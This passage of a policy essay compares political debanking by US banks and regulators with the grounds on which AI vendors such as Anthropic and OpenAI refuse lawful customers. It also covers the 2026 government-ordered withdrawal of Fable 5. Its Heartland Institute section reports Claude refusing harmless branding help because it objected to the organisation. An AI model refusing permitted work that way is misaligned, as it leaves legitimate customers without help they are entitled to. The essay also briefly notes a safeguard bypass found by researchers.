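Other parts of the government followed. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small firms, told lenders to stop debanking, review their past decisions, report what they found and reinstate customers, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). On 22 August Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a bill to write the order into law, which would stop a later president from simply revoking it. RegReport's *Bulletins aim to ‘end weaponization of financial system’* (2025) reported in September that the bill was before two committees and the House had taken no further action.

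### The rule that restrains regulators

In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule, effective 9 June, that removes reputation risk from bank supervision. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) defines reputation risk as the risk that a bank's conduct could harm "public perception of the institution" for reasons unrelated to its financial or operational condition. The definition applies no matter what officials call the risk.

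The agencies may no longer criticise a bank, "formally or informally", because of reputation risk. They also may not require or encourage a bank to close an account or withhold a service because of the customer's political or religious views or protected speech. The rule covers pressure by phone call and letter, which the FDIC used against the Chicago bank in 2013. The FDIC's 2015 safeguard applied only to requests to close deposit accounts, but the new rule also covers other products and services, such as payment processing. Officials also may not press a bank to take on a customer for the sake of the bank's reputation.

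The protection is weaker for unpopular trades than for unpopular opinions. Officials may not act against a lawful business "solely" because it is politically disfavoured and they think it presents reputation risk, but a supervisor who dislikes payday lending could still urge a bank to drop a lender by pointing to weak controls or returned payments. The bank might struggle to tell whether those were the real reasons.

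The agencies gave their reasons in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. They argued that supervisors cannot predict how the public will react to a bank's clients, and that bad publicity harms banks through ordinary financial risks that examiners already check. The OCC compared its reputation ratings with bank failures and found that, after accounting for the standard composite rating of a bank's health, they did not help predict which banks would fail. Formal warnings that mentioned reputation risk did not help predict failures either.

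That is good evidence that the ratings were useless for predicting bank failures, though a scandal can cost a bank money without making it fail. The agencies also admitted that supervision for reputation risk "has at times reflected individual perspectives of agency staff". The House Oversight Committee's staff had made a similar accusation about Choke Point in 2014, and the FDIC's auditors had rejected it.

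The rule binds only the two agencies that issued it. It would not have stopped the Justice Department's subpoenas, Sheriff Dart's letter to Visa or Senator Lieberman's appeal over WikiLeaks. It also puts no duty on banks, which may still drop a client to avoid bad publicity, and it does not affect Mastercard's reputation clause.

### The FTC's letters and the state laws

In March 2026 the FTC sent public warning letters to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, which the bank regulators' rule would not cover. The NewsLink Group (2026), which publishes a magazine for bankers, explained that a payment company might break the FTC Act by helping its member banks debank customers. According to LexBlog, the FTC objected to companies cutting off law-abiding people because those people had attracted the attention of "public officials, activists, or even foreign governments".

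The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires a company to accept every lawful customer.

The deception test could still apply to some payment companies. Mastercard said in August 2025 that it allowed all lawful purchases, but its rules let it bar lawful sales that might damage its brand. A seller who had relied on the statement might call it misleading. A company that openly reserves the right to refuse anyone is harder to accuse of deception. The unfairness test might help a seller on the MATCH blacklist, who can do little to avoid the harm, but the payment company would argue that the list prevents fraud.

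The FTC's earlier cases against payment companies concerned misleading fees, contract terms and help given to fraudsters. Its new position is also hard to reconcile with its case against Pornhub's owner six months earlier, when one of its commissioners said pressure from card companies had forced changes. That case differed because Pornhub had carried unlawful videos, but a network that receives a campaigner's complaint may not know whether the content is lawful. It could now face trouble with the FTC if it acts before finding out, and a lawsuit from a victim if it waits too long.

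Some states have gone further and regulated refusals directly. Florida passed a law in 2023 that bars banks from refusing people because of their political opinions or religious beliefs. Tennessee followed in 2024 with a law for the largest banks, which also lets refused customers demand specific reasons. Spencer Fane describes a growing number of similar proposals, and the banking industry wants a single federal law to override them.

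### What the OCC found at nine banks

On 14 October 2026 the OCC published the results of the review that followed the executive order. The review covered JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents from the banks, totaling some 420,000 pages.

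The OCC concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks it reviewed had policies that "may have led" to refusals over customers' beliefs or lawful business. The policies restricted services to businesses in oil and gas exploration, coal, firearms, detention centres, tobacco and digital assets.

In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) counted a requirement for extra reviews and senior approval as a restriction, so a restriction did not always mean a refusal. Bank of America's current policy of sending gun clients to a risk committee would also count. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the preliminary findings a "nothing burger" because they showed closer review but no denial of service, according to Banking Dive.

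The October report did include denials. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, described several of the cases:

- In 2021 PNC refused a line of credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. One wrote that the owners' views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values".
- JPMorgan repeatedly declined to provide commercial services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records.
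- Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights, a gun-rights group, and an education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats.

A bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant that sold pro-Trump goods, according to Mullick (2026) in *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*.

Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the reputational risk had hardly changed. That suggests the bank was also considering what the new administration would think.

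The cases involve customers on both the left and the right, so it is less likely that the OCC simply searched for conservative victims. But Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, overstated the findings when he called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated. The OCC acknowledged that it could not measure how common debanking was, and not every case showed that politics had caused a refusal. TD Bank, for example, worried about the views of an anti-immigration charity that had applied for a pandemic relief loan, but the charity withdrew because it did not qualify.

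The OCC announced no fines. Gould said he was considering further changes to supervision. The OCC already takes improper debanking into account when it decides on certain licence applications, so a bank that needs its approval has a reason to keep controversial clients.

The CFPB responded within a day. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) called the bureau's action against the nine banks one of its few moves under the current administration. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warned that the campaign might exceed the bureau's authority and break its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". Levitin had raised the problem the previous December, calling the banks' actions "100% legal". Federal law forbids some kinds of discrimination, including by race, but has no general ban on refusing a customer over politics.

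### How common is political debanking?

People who play down the problem most often use the Reuters count that Anthony cited, which found 35 complaints out of 8,361, or about 0.4 per cent. According to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025), Reuters looked for the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" and "Christian" in detailed complaints about closed current and savings accounts that the CFPB had received since 2012. None of the 35 offered proof. ProPublica cited the count when it wrote that no evidence had emerged that banks were rejecting Republicans over their politics, but the OCC has since published internal records from PNC and JPMorgan.

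Both results can be correct. Reuters counted complaints about closed personal accounts, while the OCC's best-documented cases concern businesses and campaign groups that wanted a loan or commercial services. Those cases probably would not have appeared among the complaints Reuters searched.

The keyword search also depends on customers guessing why their bank dropped them. Brian Knight of the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, pointed out that a bank need not tell customers much about why it is closing their accounts. The search would miss a customer who suspected politics but wrote only "because I support Trump", or one who wrote "because I am Muslim", because neither phrase contains any of the four words. It could also overcount, since some of the 35 customers may have been wrong about their bank's reasons.

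The Reuters count could be far too low and political closures would still be a small minority. If, to take an invented figure, only one in ten customers who lost an account over politics or religion guessed the reason and used one of those words, the true number would be 350, or about 4 per cent of the complaints.

A Senate Banking Committee analysis estimated that complaints to the government represent only a small fraction of the people affected by debanking, and that the problem could reach millions. It found that the four largest banks accounted for more than half of the complaints, including 1,423 about closures at JPMorgan Chase. These banks have the most customers, so the totals don't show that they close a larger share of accounts than smaller banks.

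The OCC could read what bank employees wrote to each other, which customers could not. But it published examples without saying how many applications the banks had received or how many they had refused for other reasons. Its examples can therefore prove that political refusals happened, but not even roughly how many there were. Even internal records are an imperfect guide to motive, as the altered files at JPMorgan show.

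A random sample of refused applications would give a better estimate, if investigators could read the banks' files on each one. The CFPB was looking into the extent of debanking when Trump took office in January 2025, according to ProPublica. That September, it gave its enforcement lawyers a week to report any evidence about account closures from the past five years of investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens 'Debanking' Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*. The request could only turn up what earlier investigations had happened to collect.

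### The Trump Organization and Capital One

The Trump Organization's lawsuit against Capital One shows how hard it is to prove a bank's motive even when everyone agrees that it closed the accounts. The company alleged that the bank closed hundreds of its accounts because of politics. The closures followed the Capitol riot of January 2021, when the company also faced investigations. Either objection to Trump's politics or fear of being drawn into a legal case could explain the timing.

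Anthony considers the second explanation more likely. According to American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking*, he argues that legal exposure, opaque international transactions or incomplete disclosures could explain even the best-known cases, including this one. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to check for these kinds of risk.

A bank's claim that it refused a customer because of money-laundering concerns is particularly hard to test. US law forbids banks to reveal, even in lawsuits, that they have reported a customer to the authorities for suspicious activity. A bank with real suspicions may therefore be unable to produce its best evidence, and a bank that had none can give the same vague answer. In October, the OCC accepted that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". Tennessee's right to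 specific reasons cannot solve this problem, because state law does not override the federal ban.

Politics is a less likely cause of a refusal if the bank began its review before the riot, and a more likely one if the bank kept other clients with similar risks. Checking either requires the bank's internal records, which a customer can normally get only by suing and defeating the bank's early attempts to end the case.

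In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Eric Trump whether he planned to refile the suit against Capital One (Berry 2026, *Warren asks Eric Trump about CFPB pick, Capital One lawsuit*). His father, President Trump, had just nominated a Capital One executive to head the CFPB, one of the agencies responsible for investigating debanking. The president has a separate case, filed in January 2026, against JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. JPMorgan denies closing his accounts for political reasons.

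### Who wants banks to have a duty?

Opinion on debanking does not follow strict party lines. The Alliance Defending Freedom supported the executive order. Amanda Jackson of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of progressive groups, called debanking "an excuse for political attacks" and wanted more attention to poorer people who cannot get accounts. Crypto entrepreneurs, many of whom backed Trump's campaign, joined the conservative side after regulators warned banks in 2023 about the risks of digital assets.

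JPMorgan told Reuters that it supported a national ban on closing accounts for political or religious reasons. Such a ban would place little burden on a bank that says it never does this, and one national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state laws. A duty to justify every refusal with measurable risks, as in the 2021 rule, would be a much greater burden. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, backed the change that directs supervisors to focus on "material financial risk", which reduces pressure on banks without limiting their choice of customers.

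These are the views of organised groups, while ordinary customers mostly complain about other things. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* describes an analysis by the consultancy McCarthy Hatch, which found that customers objected to closures without notice or explanation and to losing access to their money, often for 30 to 60 days. A rule against political closures would not help most of them, but a duty to give notice and return the money quickly would, whatever the bank's motive.

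Anthony objects to a duty on banks mainly because it punishes the party that came under pressure. If officials cause most closures, as he believes, a bank that gave in to its supervisor in 2013 could face penalties from the same supervisor now. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* similarly notes that banks must follow today's requirements and may later suffer for it. Gould had told the FDIC's board in April that regulators and banks had too often used reputation risk as a pretext, according to the OCC. JPMorgan also attributed the industry's excessive caution to years of regulatory scrutiny.

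Anthony wants Congress to end the use of reputation risk in bank supervision and the confidentiality that stops banks from telling customers why their accounts were closed. Ending the confidentiality would expose pressure from officials and give wrongly suspected customers a chance to correct mistakes. It could also alert real money launderers that the authorities were watching them, which the confidentiality is meant to prevent.

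His objection is strongest in cases like the one in Chicago, where a bank wanted to keep a payday lender as a customer but gave in to repeated FDIC pressure. It is weaker in the cases from the OCC's report. The PNC employee who disliked a media company's owners cited the bank's values, not a regulator's demand, and the April 2026 rule still allows a bank to refuse the same customer.

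## On what grounds do AI vendors refuse lawful customers?

Anthropic is at least as free to turn a customer away as PNC was. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its model Claude, let it end an agreement "for convenience", meaning without a reason, on 30 days' notice. It may suspend an account without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its policies, or if serving the customer would cause "a material increase in the cost". Banks that dropped payday lenders during Operation Choke Point also weighed the cost of serving them, though this was not usually written into the contract.

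AI vendors tend to give a reason for refusing lawful customers. Their published reasons range from where a customer's owners are located to how a user treats the model.

### Ownership and location

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia. Until September 2025, a company from one of those countries could get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by barring any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. The Decoder called it the first such change by a major US AI company.

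Anthropic's main reason was security. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. It also gave a reason closer to its own business, that the excluded companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and then compete with US technology companies.

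An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The card networks gave up very little when they dropped Backpage. Anthropic was willing to lose far more, which suggests that it took the security argument seriously, although the rule also kept its model from potential rivals.

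Anthropic's ownership test mainly affects customers the company could legally serve, because its commercial terms separately prohibit access wherever US export controls or sanctions forbid it.

Ownership can be hard to work out. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 80 per cent of a software firm in Amsterdam. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake in the Amsterdam firm is 48 per cent, just under a majority. But it controls the holding company, which controls the Amsterdam firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy covers control as well as majority ownership, so the Amsterdam firm would probably lose access.

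In November 2026 Russian news channels reported that Anthropic was about to introduce a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that Anthropic had only clarified its existing rule, and that its list of supported countries was the same as in May. According to Meduza, the rule excludes three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
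- companies registered in such a region, and their employees, even if the employees are somewhere else;
- companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

An engineer who lives in Berlin and works for a Moscow company therefore loses access because of her employer.

Nationality is not one of the tests, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French firm should qualify. But Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes users whose accounts were closed after they showed Chinese passports, and others who passed the check and kept their access. Users with Russian passports made similar complaints to Meduza in October.

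If Anthropic closed accounts because of a passport alone, it went beyond its published rule. The users' reports can't establish that it did, because a log-in from an unsupported country or a suspicion of unauthorised resale may also trigger an identity check. Anthropic had not published the number of identity checks or resulting closures by 12 November. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers breaches of all its policies, including fraud and misuse, so it doesn't show how many lawful customers the region rule excluded.

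### Competition

Anthropic curtailed Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025 because OpenAI might buy the coding start-up, not because of anything Windsurf had done with the model. The sale later fell through.

Windsurf was a customer that might become part of a rival, but Anthropic's terms apply to a much larger group. Customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service", train competing models or resell access without approval. Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, so any start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude breaks the first rule, read literally. Anthropic still sells to such companies, so in practice it can choose when to treat a customer as a competitor. Each new product it launches turns more of its customers into possible competitors.

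Anthropic has an ordinary commercial defence, since few companies would willingly supply a main rival with their best product. That defence is weaker when there are very few suppliers. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends “Net Neutrality for AI”* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell applications as well as access to their models. A start-up that switches between them may therefore still be buying from a competitor.

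None of the payment disputes were about competition. Visa does not publish leaked documents or sell guns, so it had nothing to gain when a merchant in those trades failed. A card network's refusal may be overcautious or unfair, but an AI vendor can also win sales by refusing a customer it competes with.

### Resale

OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 that it would review outside services that give users direct access to its models. The review requirement took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes reports that it covers model routers, which send each request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which let a company reach many models through one connection. To keep their access, these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

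The start-up that makes the paralegal's research tool decides what the tool does, whereas a gateway passes on whatever its users type. OpenAI sees the gateway's account but may not know who is behind each request, much as a bank may know a payment processor but not the merchants it serves. OpenAI makes the gateway responsible for its users, a role similar to an acquirer's.

Acquirers with that kind of responsibility avoid customers who cost too much to check. A gateway could do the same with a small security firm or an anonymous user, and a small gateway might be unable to afford the checks. In either case, a lawful user would lose access to the model through that gateway, even though OpenAI had no objection to them.

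Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars resale through unauthorised means, such as services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. It also prohibits helping anyone get around the region rule. A banned customer may not return through a new account or someone else's. This last rule resembles the card industry's MATCH list, but it covers only Anthropic's own bans, whereas any acquirer that searches for a merchant can see its MATCH entry.

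### Dangerous capability

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was much better at hacking software than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems, and later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic chose to withhold the model itself, whereas the US government imposed some later restrictions.

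Most refused customers had done nothing to cause the refusal and could not remove the reason for it. Neither a lawful security company outside the programme nor a criminal gang could buy the model. The argument for treating them alike is that Anthropic could not easily tell them apart, and that one mistake might let an attacker into thousands of systems.

That argument is strong if the model made software flaws much easier to exploit, since attackers need to exploit them. The chosen defenders benefit more from the model's ability to find flaws, because they have to find them before they can fix them.

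In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose request is passed on gets an answer, but not from the model she chose. Card payments have no equivalent to this partial refusal.

OpenAI sells cyber models through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that requires review. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, each approval covers only a named person or service, one project and one model. The strongest access needs a separate approval, and proof of identity alone is not enough.

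Automated systems also monitor for suspicious activity and can cut off access while OpenAI reviews it. OpenAI acknowledges that "legitimate security research or defensive work may occasionally be flagged". If 200 analysts at a security firm share one account and one analyst's work triggers the system, all 200 may lose access. If the firm attaches a separate identifier to each analyst's requests, OpenAI may suspend only that analyst, after a human review and warnings. The firm can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends.

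Visa and Mastercard stopped payments for every ad on Backpage, including ads for flats. OpenAI can be more selective, but only if its customer has done some of the sorting.

Anthropic runs similar schemes for security work and the life sciences. Its usage policy permits security testing with the system owner's consent, but its automated safeguards may still block such work, and customers who prove their credentials can have those safeguards adjusted. Operation Choke Point led some banks to drop all payday lenders because telling honest lenders from dishonest ones cost too much. Schemes like Anthropic's move part of that cost to the applicant, which gives a vendor less reason to refuse a whole trade. But they favour large, established firms that have the paperwork over independent researchers who may be equally honest.

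### Subject matter

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, states that its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". The FDIC's 2011 list named kinds of merchant, such as gun sellers and payday lenders, but Anthropic mostly names kinds of work, so a business in a controversial trade may open an account and use Claude for its payroll.

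| Subject | How financial companies have treated it | What Anthropic's policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Gun shops can take cards. Bank of America refused for some years to lend to makers of military-style guns. | Bars anyone from using Claude to design, make, modify or test weapons. |
| Adult content | Mastercard accepts pornography sites that document the age and identity of everyone shown. | Bars all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. |
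| Political work | Some banks turned away media and campaign groups over their views. | Allows campaign material, but bars deceiving voters, faking endorsements and suppressing turnout by deception or intimidation. |

Refusing particular uses rather than whole trades helps some businesses more than others. A licensed gunmaker may use Claude to answer customers' emails but not to improve a trigger, although both are legal. A company that sells interactive erotic fiction has hardly any use for the model if it can't write explicit material, so the restriction has nearly the same effect as closing the company's account.

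Anthropic is stricter than Mastercard about adult content, even though a scene in a novel, unlike a video, cannot record a real assault. Anthropic's policy separately prohibits sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images, and it does not explain why it also bars lawful erotic writing.

Some of the policy's wording could affect other lawful trades. It forbids "predatory lending" alongside pyramid schemes, but doesn't define the term. A payday lender that follows state law might read the rule as a ban on illegal loans, while a reviewer who shared the FDIC officials' opinion of the industry might apply it to all payday loans. The policy also lists facilitating prostitution among the illegal activities it prohibits, so it is unclear whether a licensed brothel in Nevada or Germany may use Claude for help with its website.

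Vendors can change such rules, as Anthropic has done for political work. It once prohibited all campaign and lobbying content. In August 2025, after users complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. The November 2026 version also lifted the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

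For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent broke its election rules. That is roughly 250 ordinary conversations about elections for each violation, which suggests that Anthropic's old ban on campaign content blocked a lot of harmless work in order to prevent a small amount of abuse.

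The second percentage is a rough estimate, since 0.002 per cent of 250,000 is only five conversations. It also describes ordinary users of an app, whereas organised operations are more likely to work through the API or many accounts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The new policy puts the rules against this in one section, which covers both commercial and political deception.

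Anthropic may also sign contracts with some government customers that adapt its restrictions to their public mission, if it judges the safeguards adequate. It offers no such arrangement to private gunmakers, even fully licensed ones.

### A refused request: the Heartland Institute

In June 2026 Donald Kendal wrote in The Blaze, a conservative news site, that Claude had refused to help his employer. Kendal is a director at the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. A colleague was using Claude to design a website for the institute's climate conferences and asked for ideas to make the Heartland branding more prominent.

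Claude declined. In the reply Kendal quotes, it described Heartland as known for promoting climate change denial and said that even design help would have the effect of "making climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". It offered to help if it had misread the situation.

Kendal writes of AI companies denying people access to their tools, but by his own account Claude refused only a request. Heartland still had access, and Claude had been working on the website until then. But the reason for the refusal was closer to deplatforming than to an ordinary content rule, because Claude objected to the organisation and its message. Ideas for placing a logo are harmless in themselves, and Claude would presumably have helped a dental association with the same task.

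The usage policy gives some basis for the refusal, because it prohibits creating or spreading misleading information about "medical, health, or science issues". But nobody had asked Claude to write about the climate. If making a site more persuasive counts as spreading its claims, correcting its spelling or speeding up its pages might count too, since almost any competent help benefits an organisation's message. A rule read that broadly would exclude Heartland altogether, although Anthropic says it does not bar whole lines of business.

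A model's refusal results from its training, so it would be a mistake to treat the reply as Anthropic's decision. Someone at Valitor chose to close DataCell's payment gateway, but Anthropic's employees may never have considered Heartland. The same request can also produce a different answer each time. The explanation in the reply is weaker evidence of motive than the PNC employee's message about the bank's values, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

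Anthropic is still responsible for what it sells. A customer who can't finish a task is just as badly off when no human made the decision to refuse, and if a company's training makes such refusals common, they have the same effect as a policy. The important question is whether they are common, which one conversation isn't enough to establish.

The evidence is also thin. It comes from the organisation that was refused, through a director who heard it from a colleague. Kendal does not reproduce the whole conversation or report what happened if the colleague accepted Claude's offer to clarify. His article includes no comment from Anthropic. The episode also suits his wider argument about technology companies and conservatives.

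His claim is easier to test than a claim of political debanking, however. Anyone with access to Claude can send the same branding request many times, changing only the name of the organisation, and compare the refusal rates for climate sceptics, environmental campaigners and groups with no public position. A refused bank customer can't run a similar test by applying repeatedly under different names. A consistent gap in Claude's refusal rates would be strong evidence of bias in the model, even without internal emails.

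### Conduct towards the model

The newest ground for refusal is mistreatment of the AI model itself, which has no counterpart in payments. Since 12 November Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It says the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) lists the company's exemptions, including ordinary frustration, dark themes in creative work and model testing.

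Card networks act to protect customers, victims or their own brands. Anthropic's ban on sustained, needless abuse of AI models is partly for the possible benefit of the model, although the company says Claude's moral status is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). A sceptic would object that insulting a program is lawful and harms nobody. The case for the rule is that it restricts users very little, since anyone with a reason for harsh treatment is exempt, and it avoids a wrong if models turn out to have interests that matter.

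The usual penalty on Claude.ai and the coding tool Claude Code is mild, since Claude ends the conversation and the user can immediately start another. Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025, for rare cases in which attempts to redirect the user had failed. But the prohibition is now in the usage policy, which lets Anthropic suspend or close an account for any violation. Customers' protection against suspension or closure is Anthropic's assurance about extreme cases, which appears in its announcement but not in the rule.

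## When is a government behind an AI vendor's refusal?

Anthropic wrote its own region rule, usage policy and ban on abusing models, but its customers lost two models in June 2026 because the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a new model to about 20 companies at the White House's request. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had tried to punish Anthropic for restricting how the armed forces could use Claude.

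These cases can be compared with the payment disputes by asking whether officials issued a formal order, whether they stated a legal basis, whether there is a public record, and whether anyone affected could contest the decision. Courts use the test in *NRA v. Vullo* to decide whether an official coerced a company, whereas these questions concern the refused customer, who may never learn that an official was involved.

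### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners. At 5.21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to end access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

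The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Its customers got no notice, though they could still use its other models.

American customers therefore lost access under an order that did not cover them. One was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting legal documents, according to The Next Web (2026). It was in much the same position as the start-up behind the paralegal's research tool. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which Legion called integral to its platform.

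Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the workaround was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

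Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a milder account. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government had given it only spoken evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern.

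Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it altogether. Sacks's account supports this, since the withdrawal he described would have affected everyone. Export law let officials achieve this through an order about foreigners.

### Whether access to a model is an export

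Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The letter stated a legal basis, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it doubtful. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia. The order covered foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

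A more basic difficulty is that using Fable 5 may not involve an export. Export control rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, and never receives its source code or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

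Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The rules don't count giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

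Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify controls on those answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

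No court settled the question. Legion sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), so an order about foreigners had led the government to decide which Americans could use the model.

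Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it disappeared. Some Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5.

Fable 5 returned with a stricter safeguard. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and flagged requests went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A programmer whose request goes to the weaker model is told that a safeguard blocked it. Unless she has read Anthropic's announcement, she has no reason to connect the block with the Commerce Department.

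Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another forced withdrawal could interfere with the sale. A vendor in that position may agree to restrictions before anyone orders them.

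Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the June order had none of those qualities.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency sets. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and "collaborate" with officials in choosing those partners.

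The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. The clause ruling this out applies only to the section on frontier models, so Commerce could still use its export powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company passed over as a trusted partner could not sue under it.

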